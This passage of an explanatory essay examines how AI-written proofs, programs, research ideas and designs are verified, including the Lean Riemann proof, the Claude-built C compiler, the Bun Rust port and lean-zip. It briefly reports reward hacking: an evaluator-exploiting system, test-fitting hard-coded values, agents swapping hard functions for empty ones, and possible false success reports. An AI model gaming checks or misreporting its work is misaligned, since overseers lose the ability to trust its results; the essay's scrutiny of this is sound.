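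About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the argument that they had found with help from various AI models. He gave no details and did not say whether the overall strategy could work. The manuscript is also unfinished. On page 522, Masullo left a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros are. On 29 November, Datta reported that the paper's logic had gaps and that Masullo himself called the paper incomplete.

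Number theorists have another reason to be cautious, because an earlier proof of the hypothesis that Masullo worked on did not hold up. Lean users have started discussing what it would take to formalise the new manuscript, which is currently a proposed strategy and not an established second proof.

Masullo's readers can follow his approach and ask him about it, but they don't know whether it works. By contrast, mathematicians had excellent evidence that the Lean proof was correct before anyone could explain it. Lean would have revealed a gap like the one on page 522, because an omitted proof either stops the file from compiling or appears in the list of axioms.

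### One computer marking another's work

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that using one computer program to check another's work is not circular, because the two programs work in completely different ways. Claude produces text by statistical methods that can go wrong unpredictably, whereas Lean's kernel applies fixed logical rules. The kernel therefore cannot share Claude's blind spots, as a second language model might.

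The article also argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in a version written in another language. This is reasonable for accidental errors, but Kumar's false disproof shows that someone can deliberately combine separate bugs in two checkers. The checkers are also not always fully independent. Lean4lean had the same flaw as Lean's kernel because its developers copied that part of the design.

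AI systems also make such attacks easier to find. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to help find the kernel bug that Lean's developers fixed on 22 July, and Trail of Bits found its string-handling fault while experimenting with GPT-5.6. A system rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof could in principle learn to exploit a bug, much as Sakana's kernels exploited their evaluator. Longer code would have more places to hide such an exploit.

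This explanation is very unlikely for the Riemann proof. A false proof would have had to pass Lean's kernel, nanoda and the other outside checkers, including two whose designs have been proved to accept only true theorems. A computer error is also very unlikely, because people got the same results on many different machines.

Rubinstein used Anthropic's Claude Code to run his tests, so Claude had a small part in the checking too. A dishonest or careless agent could report a success that never happened, but the verdicts came from the checkers. Rubinstein published their output, and Sutherland and others reached the same conclusion separately.

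People still had to decide whether the short formal statement matches what Riemann meant, and which checkers to trust. Human experts also make mistakes with long proofs. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles announced in 1993 had a serious gap, which he and Richard Taylor took about a year to repair. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, judged the formalised Riemann proof "exceedingly likely to be correct", according to ENTER.CO.

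## Checking large programs written by AI

The Riemann hypothesis takes two lines to state in Lean, so experts could agree on what Alpöge's 17 million lines had to prove. Most programs have no comparable statement of what they must do. Bun, for example, is a JavaScript toolkit that runs programs, installs packages, bundles files and imitates dozens of modules from an older toolkit, Node.js. Nobody has written down what it should do with every possible input, and its users may rely on behaviour that its makers never considered.

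Even a short specification is easy to get wrong. For sorting, "the output is in order" is not enough, because an empty list like GenProg's satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. That still doesn't cover speed, memory use or the order of tied items.

Some requirements concern how a program runs, not what it outputs. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, gives the example of a cryptographic library whose running time varies slightly with the secret key. It may return the right answer every time, but an attacker who measures the delays can learn something about the key. De Moura is Lean's chief architect, so he has an interest in persuading people to prove that programs meet such requirements.

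### From examples to proofs

The simplest check is an example test, which runs the program on one input and compares the result with a known answer. The official description of Zstandard, a file compression format, includes three worked examples of a table that every decompressor has to build. A programmer can test all three quickly, but code that passes may still build the wrong table in another case.

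Random testing runs a program on many generated inputs. Nobody has worked out the correct outputs, so the tester checks a property that should always hold. For instance, compressing a file and then decompressing it should return the original. In fuzzing, a common variant, the tester feeds the program strange or damaged inputs and watches for crashes.

If each test draws its input independently and in the same way, one can calculate how much a clean run shows. Suppose the program fails on a fraction p of such inputs. The probability that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

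(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a program passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.03%. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The bound is about 3 divided by the number of passes, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A service that handles a million similar requests a day could still fail 300 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion passes.

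The bound does not cover inputs that arrive in some other way. Suppose a function for adding two 32-bit numbers gives the wrong answer for exactly one pair. There are 2^64 pairs, so a billion random tests have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of finding the fault, but an attacker who knows the pair can trigger it every time.

If another program already does the same job, testers can compare the two programs' outputs. This catches wrong answers that break no obvious property and cause no crash. It is still sampling, so the 3/n rule applies here too, and it can't reveal a mistake that both programs share.

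A formal proof covers every input, but until recently writing one took too much work for most projects. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming, according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). They wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C.

The blog's author then tried language models on the Zstandard table. The models proved that every table the code produces has the right size, that each decoding step leads to a valid entry, and that the table has two other properties a fast decompressor relies on. This took about 20 minutes and a fraction of the quota on a $20 monthly subscription. The models had to change some of the code to make it easier to reason about, and the finished decompressor was ten times slower than the standard one.

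The specification can be a program. De Moura recommends writing a version so simple that it is obviously correct, then having an AI write a fast version and prove that the two always give the same result. In a talk in March 2026, de Moura showed a three-line function that applies an operation to every item in a tree. Given this function, an AI system wrote 70 lines containing an optimised version and the proof.

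Engineers can also prove properties of code that wasn't written in Lean. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translate cryptographic code from the language Rust into Lean and use AI provers to show that it matches a mathematical specification. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, is working with the makers of the messaging app Signal to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust implementation.

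### A C compiler tested against another compiler

A C compiler translates programs written in C into processor instructions. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes how he had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write one at Anthropic in early 2026. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, without internet access, for just under $20,000.

No agent was in charge. Each one claimed a task by writing a small file so that the others would pick something else. Carlini had outlined the compiler and specified a few parts of the design, but he put most of his effort into the tests. He writes that the program that checks the agents' work must be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem.

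While hundreds of ordinary tests were failing for different reasons, the agents could easily divide the work. But when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, all 16 got stuck on the same bug, each fixing it and overwriting the others' changes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC, an established C compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the files compiled with Claude's compiler weren't the cause. If it didn't, an agent could hand some of those files back to GCC and try again until it had narrowed down the cause. This let different agents work on different bugs. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together, so the agents also had to search for pairs.

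The finished compiler builds a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Carlini lists several faults. The compiler relies on GCC for one step of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own code for that step is over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a runnable program, were still buggy. The code it generates runs slower than GCC's does with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. By the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked before, and Carlini could not get Claude to avoid this.

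De Moura's more serious charge is that the compiler contains fixed values added to satisfy the tests and "will not generalize". Carlini doesn't mention this. The charge can't be true of the whole compiler, because it handles large projects such as the PostgreSQL database, but it may well be true of parts, since the agents worked towards passing those tests.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

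Bun has over 22 million downloads a month. Until 2026, its developers wrote most of it in Zig, a language where the programmer decides when to release each piece of memory. Releasing memory too early can crash a program or open a security hole, and forgetting to release it makes the program use more and more memory. In most Rust code, the compiler adds the code that releases memory and rejects any code that might use that memory afterwards.

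In May 2026, Bun's creator, Sumner, had Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust. The port took 11 days and would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, and says that they would never have done it. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he is describing his employer's product, but he is unusually specific about what went wrong.

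He began with about three hours of discussion with Claude on how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, which became a written guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents worked through all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the new code, without the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case, a reviewer noticed that code which had compiled without errors would release a piece of memory while another component was still using it, and then release it again.

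According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, but none of the code worked yet. The rest of the time was spent on some 16,000 compiler errors and then on the tests. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output, and when he found a recurring mistake, he changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. For example, agents asked to make the code compile at one point replaced the difficult functions with empty ones.

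Bun's existing tests could check the port because they are written in TypeScript, which runs the same way whichever language Bun is written in. On one Linux system, the tests make 1,386,826 checks. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the agents had not skipped or deleted any tests.

Bun's tests are neither random nor independent of the program. People chose them, often because of bugs they had already found, and the agents kept changing the code until it passed. Putting 1,386,826 into the 3/n formula therefore does not show that Bun fails about twice in a million uses.

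The new version had at least 19 faults that the old one did not, all of which the team had fixed by July. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one kind of internal check always runs in Zig, but Rust leaves its equivalent out of the version that users receive. In one place the check also did necessary work, which was lost with it. Another fault came from a temporary value that an agent had left in place, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the lower limit.

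After the merge, the team started fuzzing the parts of Bun that read code and data files. A hundred billion runs led to about 15 fixes. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer takes responsibility for some operations that the compiler can't check.

The port also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version, by Sumner's count. In one test that bundled the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of the program.

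### A compression library with a proof

zlib is a widely used library for compressing data. Kim Morrison of Lean FRO had Claude, with no special training in theorem proving, convert it to Lean. The result, lean-zip, is smaller in scope than Bun or the C compiler, but it comes with a proof. De Moura reports that Claude worked with minimal human guidance, though he doesn't give the length of the code or the time it took. It first wrote a readable version, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then proved theorems about it. A faster version, with a proof that it matches the readable one, was still in progress when he wrote in February 2026.

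The main theorem states that, for any data smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes) and at any compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. Claude needed some size limit to complete the proof and chose one that was large enough, so the limit does not reflect anything about zlib.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that lean-zip compresses anything, since two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. It also doesn't cover files compressed by other programs. Confidence that lean-zip implements zlib's format has to come from its other theorems and from the tests.

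kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes an attempt to break it. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that the Claude agent doing the testing wouldn't know that the code had been verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with 105,823,818 runs in total, and also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks on zlib.

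It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which had no theorems. This code used the size listed in the archive without checking it, so a 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on to run. To store n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24 bytes of memory. A 64-bit computer counts up to 2^64 − 1 and then starts again from zero, so if n is 2^64 − 1, the runtime requests only 23 bytes. The program may then write far more than 23 bytes into that space. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. No theorem about lean-zip could have revealed it, because every such theorem assumes that the runtime works.

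A fuzzer favours inputs that reach new parts of the program. This makes it better at finding bugs, but its runs are not random samples, so they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users will meet a bug. If all those runs had been clean random samples, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below 1 in 35 million.

Earlier researchers saw the same pattern in CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. As kirancodes recalls, random testing in 2011 found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) presents a compiler that Claude Code wrote and proved correct in Lean, and states that the proofs mean nobody needs to audit the verified parts. The CompCert bugs are a reason to be careful with that claim. The moderator of the mailing list where the paper was announced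 thought it "a wee bit aggressive" to claim that such proofs make testing unnecessary.

### New code for old behaviour

None of the three programs is a new design in the way that Thompson's circuit was. The Bun port is deliberately close to a line-by-line translation, so that the team could still navigate the code. The C compiler is new code, but it is meant to accept the same language as GCC. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler Clang, found it closer to a competent textbook implementation than to experimental research. The zlib format dates from the 1990s, and Claude's contribution was the proof.

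In these results, AI more clearly exceeds people in the amount of work it can do than in skill. Engineers have translated large programs, written compilers and proved code correct before, but very few would translate half a million lines just to get rid of memory bugs.

The best examples of large programs written by AI reproduce existing programs, because an existing program supplies the tests and sometimes the right answer for any input. Someone who asks for a program unlike any other has to supply the tests and the right answers themselves.

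### Who still reads the code?

Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reads and approves before it is merged into the program. The most detailed evidence on how AI affects this review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

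Over ten months, the company's average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of changes, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
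| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People approved about half of all changes without comment both before and after, so most of the lost human review was review with written comments. Yet the share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but they point out that this measure misses unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI tools and did not assign the tools at random, so other companies may see different results.

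Public projects show a weaker version of the trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", a separate group in the analysis, the review rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so some of these people evidently tended to skip review already.

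AI reviewers don't seem to have made it easier for people to keep up with code review. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said AI review helped with quality and speed, but those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up.

People also learn how a program works by reviewing or writing it. In Shen and Tamkin's controlled study, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), professional software engineers had to learn an unfamiliar library with or without AI help. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards, a difference of nearly three quarters of a standard deviation, and were not significantly faster. Screen recordings suggested that people who used the AI to understand the library learned about as much as those without it, while people who had it do the work learned less. But participants chose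 how to use the AI, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

AI help doesn't always have this effect. The same paper describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without it. The gains were largest among those who asked for explanations. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. It found that a style of practice associated with AI was linked to slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had reached elite competitions.

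These studies measure what individuals learn, not whether a team can still repair a large program that none of its members wrote or read. Finding that out will take years of maintaining such programs.

### Code as compiler output

Some companies have deliberately stopped reading the code. In February 2026, three engineers at StrongDM, which makes security software, described a "Software Factory" in which agents write, test and release programs. According to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, people at StrongDM write specifications, choose test scenarios and watch the scores. Under the company's instructions to its agents, people must not review code.

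The usual defence is that programmers already run code they haven't read. A compiler turns their C or Rust into millions of machine instructions that hardly anyone looks at. Giving up writing those instructions by hand let people build much larger programs. Human review is also less reliable than its defenders tend to assume. De Moura mentions Heartbleed, a mistake in the security library OpenSSL that exposed private data and survived two years of code review. A person who spent five seconds on each line of the new Bun would need about six months of eight-hour days, and the code would have changed by then.

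But a compiler works from a fixed specification. The rules of C define what a C program means, so if the compiler's output does something else, the compiler is wrong. A request in English leaves most of the program's behaviour open. Two agents given the same request could write programs that differ in anything the request doesn't specify, and neither would be wrong by any written standard. A compiler's mistakes also tend to be found because huge numbers of people use the same compiler on different programs, whereas an agent's output may be a program that nobody has ever run before.

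The comparison with compilers therefore holds for only some AI-written code. It works best for code like lean-zip's verified core, where people can read a short theorem instead of the code, provided they notice what the theorem leaves out. It works partly for the Bun port, because people can settle most disputes about what the new version should do by checking the old one. It works badly for a new program whose only specification is a paragraph of English and a set of tests that the agents could see.

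Carlini, whose job was once to test companies' software by breaking into it, worries about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified. De Moura expects AI to write the code, the proofs and drafts of the specification. He would leave people to read the specification and confirm that it matches what they meant.

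## Ideas and designs that need an experiment

The agents that translated Bun could run its tests after a change and soon find out what they had broken. No program can check a research proposal or a hypothesis about bacteria this way. Someone has to carry out the study, which may take months, and until then experts can only judge whether the idea looks promising.

### Research ideas before and after the work

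Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared a language model's research ideas with those of experts. They paid 49 natural language processing researchers $300 each to write one proposal, and promised $1,000 bonuses for the five best. Every idea had to be about prompting, which is how to word and organise requests to a language model, so that other researchers could test it without expensive hardware.

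The AI proposals came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, such as reducing social bias or improving factual accuracy, it looked up related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas. Only about 200 remained after it removed near-duplicates, and it ranked these by repeatedly comparing two at a time. Because this ranking was unreliable, one of the researchers also chose a second set of AI ideas by hand.

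Seventy-nine experts, some of whom had also written proposals, reviewed the ideas without knowing where they came from. All proposals followed one template, and a language model rewrote them in the same style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers rated the novelty of the human ideas 4.84 on average, the AI ideas 5.64, and the AI ideas chosen by hand 5.81. Both AI averages were higher than the human average by a statistically significant margin. The reviewers thought the AI ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

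The human ideas were probably not the experts' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea for the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split them in half, the two groups agreed on which ideas were among the best or worst only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the higher scores predicted better research. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each participant named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning its source. Participants spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details such as the choice of data, but not the proposed method. A new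 group of 58 experts, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, reviewed the papers and code.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, which erased the AI ideas' lead. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects this difference could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

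Si and colleagues think the main reason is that the second group of reviewers had more to judge. Reviewers of a bare proposal often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of a finished project could see whether it had worked, what it cost to run and which comparisons were missing. Some AI proposals were also less practical. Six of them called for people to judge the results, and the researchers who carried them out used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. The AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores when the team left out these six.

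Luck may explain part of the fall. The AI ideas that people carried out had originally scored about half a point higher for effectiveness than the average AI idea in the 2024 study, while the human ideas that people carried out had scored about a quarter of a point lower than the average human idea. Such scores are noisy, so both groups' scores would probably move back towards those averages when new people reviewed the ideas. But this would explain less than half of the 1.83-point difference between the two groups' changes in effectiveness.

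Both studies used a model from 2024 and covered only prompting research, so they are a poor guide to what current models can propose in other fields. They are better evidence about expert reviewers, who overrated the AI ideas when they had no results to look at.

### Agents that did the engineering

People did the experiments in the 2025 study, but in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left both the ideas and the experiments to AI. They gave an agent the central question from a research paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not find the answer online or have learned it in training. They then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. These graders had spent months on the question and knew far more about it than an ordinary reviewer.

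The team did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect that the data given to a certain type of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics chips for experiments and access to the web, but no hints about which approaches were promising.

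The team rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, but was impressed by the literature reviews and by the agents' ability to run real experiments using hundreds of hours of GPU time. The agents also repaired crashed machines without help. Most of the colleagues the team had surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents gave up on them after small tests with artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a handful of signals that might reveal a change in the data. When none worked, it argued that no such signal could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors who set the question, called this inference "a huge leap".

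The agents' AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it noticed many of the faults the authors later found. But the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, and they finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. If the reviewer objects to an agent's choice of data, the agent may have to start again, and unlike AlphaEvolve, it gets no score to show that this was the right decision.

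Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked results to make their papers look better. The agents began with bold claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them.

Two papers are a very small sample. The authors also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. To check whether the result depended on one model, the team repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software. That model also failed to produce a novel contribution, although it made better use of real data and spent its whole budget in just over two days. Stronger models have come out since, and the team plans to test some of them.

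### Chips and detectors designed in simulation

If the physics is well understood, a simulator can evaluate physical designs without a laboratory experiment, and engineers need to build only the best candidates. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023) lists three conditions for this approach: a huge number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a clear definition of success.

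Wireless chips meet these conditions. At very high frequencies, they need tiny metal structures to carry signals between their circuits, and the shape of the metal determines which signals get through. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* explains that engineers normally choose a familiar layout and then adjust its dimensions. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton instead starts from the desired behaviour and searches for a shape that produces it.

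Engineers describe this behaviour with scattering parameters. If a wave of amplitude a₁ enters a structure at port 1 and a wave of amplitude b₂ leaves at port 2, then

S₂₁ = b₂/a₁,

and |S₂₁|² is the fraction of the power that gets through. A designer might ask for at least 80% over a wide range of frequencies and almost nothing outside it.

*Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits* argues that a search without a fixed template can find solutions that a template would exclude. If a small area is divided into 16 × 16 squares, each either metal or empty, there are 2^256 possible patterns, a number with 78 digits. Fully simulating each candidate would take too long, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict the scattering parameters from the shape. A search program can then test many shapes quickly.

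In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues designed such structures together with the circuits around them. The group has built amplifiers of this kind and measured their performance, so the evidence goes beyond simulation. Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand the resulting shapes, which look random. Engineers can calculate what a given shape will do, but they can't say what any part of it is for.

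"AI-designed chip" is a generous description. According to Electronics For You, the researchers used AI to create broadband amplifiers, and designing an entire wireless chip is a goal for future work. The system also produces some layouts that don't work, so people still have to check them.

The physicists Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari applied a similar search to gravitational-wave detectors. These instruments send laser light along arms kilometres long to detect tiny changes in their length as a ripple in space passes through. The program searched for the most sensitive arrangement of lasers, mirrors and other parts under realistic limits.

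Whether to include a part is normally a yes-or-no decision, which is hard to improve gradually. The team instead started the search with a large network of possible parts, each with numerical settings that can be adjusted. The program can remove a mirror, for example, by gradually lowering its reflectivity to zero, because a mirror that reflects no light has no effect.

The search found 50 designs that outperformed the best ones known, and the team published all of them. In simulation, the designs increase the volume of space in which a detector could pick up signals by a factor of up to 50. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a 50-fold increase means detecting signals from about 3.7 times as far away. Nobody has built any of the designs as a full-scale detector, so these figures hold only if the simulator includes every important source of noise.

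The physicists understood these designs better than Sengupta's group understood its metal shapes. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* describes how they removed unnecessary parts and then linked what remained to known physical effects, and in some cases to ideas that nobody had explored. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that one design included an extra three-kilometre ring in which light circulated before it reached the sensor. It took his team months to conclude that the ring probably reduced noise by a principle Russian physicists had described decades earlier.

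A simulator contains only effects that someone has written equations for. This gives physicists a better chance of explaining a simulated design than Thompson had with his circuit, which evolved on a real chip and could use any physical effect in it. But it also keeps the search from finding a design that depends on unknown physics.

### Borrowed tails

Biologists rarely have a simulator good enough to test whether a hypothesis is true. In February 2025, Google presented its AI co-scientist, a group of agents based on its Gemini model that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London tried it on a question whose answer they had already found in the laboratory but not yet published. Kirgis and colleagues later did something similar with a much broader question.

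Penadés and Costa wanted to know how almost identical phage satellites had ended up in many different species of bacteria. Phage satellites are stretches of DNA that bacteria carry and that spread by exploiting phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium, and each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria. Satellites in one family build their own shells but have no tails.

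Over years of work, the laboratory had found that the satellites' shells leave the cell and attach to tails from various phages, and that the type of tail determines which species receives the DNA. Its experiments showed that these hybrid particles form and can carry the satellite into other species. The co-scientist produced five hypotheses in two days. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that the satellites use tails from different phages to reach more hosts.

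The system had received a summary of the problem and relevant papers, one of which contained a large part of the answer. New Scientist pointed out that Penadés's own team had published this paper in 2023 and had already stated in its title that the satellites steal phage tails. The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's interview with the two scientists, *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, therefore goes too far in describing the system as having reached the hypothesis "entirely on its own". Penadés acknowledged that the pieces had all been published separately and credited the system with putting them together.

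The remaining step was small, but the experts had not found it easy. When they wrote the 2023 paper, they believed that a satellite could take tails only from phages in the same cell. New Scientist suggested that the co-scientist may have succeeded because it overlooked this supposed limit. If so, it benefited from not starting where experts had started, as did the model that proved the conjecture about primitive sets.

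The experiments support the hypothesis no matter who or what proposed it, but they provide little evidence of how often the co-scientist's hypotheses are right. To measure that, researchers would have to test many of its proposals, including those whose answers nobody knows yet.

### An enzyme system with a disputed origin

Penadés and Costa knew what they had given the co-scientist, but in a more recent case the two sides disagree about what information the model may have had. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory and said Claude had needed "only high-level direction from our scientists".

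According to Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours*, scientists told Claude to search public databases for interesting reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA) that nobody had studied in detail. The scientists chose the enzyme family and the type of data, and Claude's agents decided which examples deserved attention. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes. They narrowed 3,500 candidate systems to 20 and wrote a report on each.

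One agent noticed an unusual arrangement in the DNA of certain phages, with a gene for an unknown protein and a row of short, evenly spaced repeats next to the gene for a reverse transcriptase. The repeats looked like those of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system. The bacterial cell copies the DNA between the repeats into short RNAs, which guide an enzyme to cut matching DNA. Scientists turned this into a gene-editing method by supplying their own guide RNAs.

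Anthropic named the new system ART. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, the company acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme and claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise other key features, including the repeats and the additional protein.

Anthropic's scientists then made the system in the laboratory and found that the row of repeats produces distinct short RNAs, which is good evidence that the repeats do something in a cell. The company thinks the system might be programmable, as CRISPR is, but says that its function is still unknown. Nobody has shown that ART edits anything, so Financial Express's headline was premature in calling it a "gene-editing tool". The results appeared in a preprint that other scientists had not reviewed. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, called the repeats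 "genuinely intriguing" in comments that Anthropic released.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that his group had been studying these enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) carried the story, and The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* adds details. Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement. He says they used data from a 2022 experiment, the same data that Anthropic says its AI found by itself.

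Mestre had also worked with Claude for three years and uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models, and he is ending his projects with Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them.

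The first part of this reply doesn't contradict Mestre, because his work on the system was unpublished. The second part would rule out the route he is worried about, but outsiders can't verify it. Claude could also have found the system independently, since the agents and Mestre's group apparently used some of the same data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, Hindustan Times reports. This suggests that several groups could have found such a system.

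Repeating the laboratory work would show whether the RNAs are real, but not how Claude came to look for them. Dated drafts could show when Mestre's group knew about the system. Someone independent would have to search Claude's training data and read the records of the agents' 21-hour run to find out whether those drafts influenced the model.

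## Making a verified proof understandable

Rana Adhikari's team took months to work out why one of its machine-designed detectors contained an extra ring of light. Mathematicians face a similar task when a computer verifies a proof that none of them can explain. In HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London distinguishes knowing that a proof exists from understanding it. People who understand a proof can build on it, perhaps by making the next conjecture.

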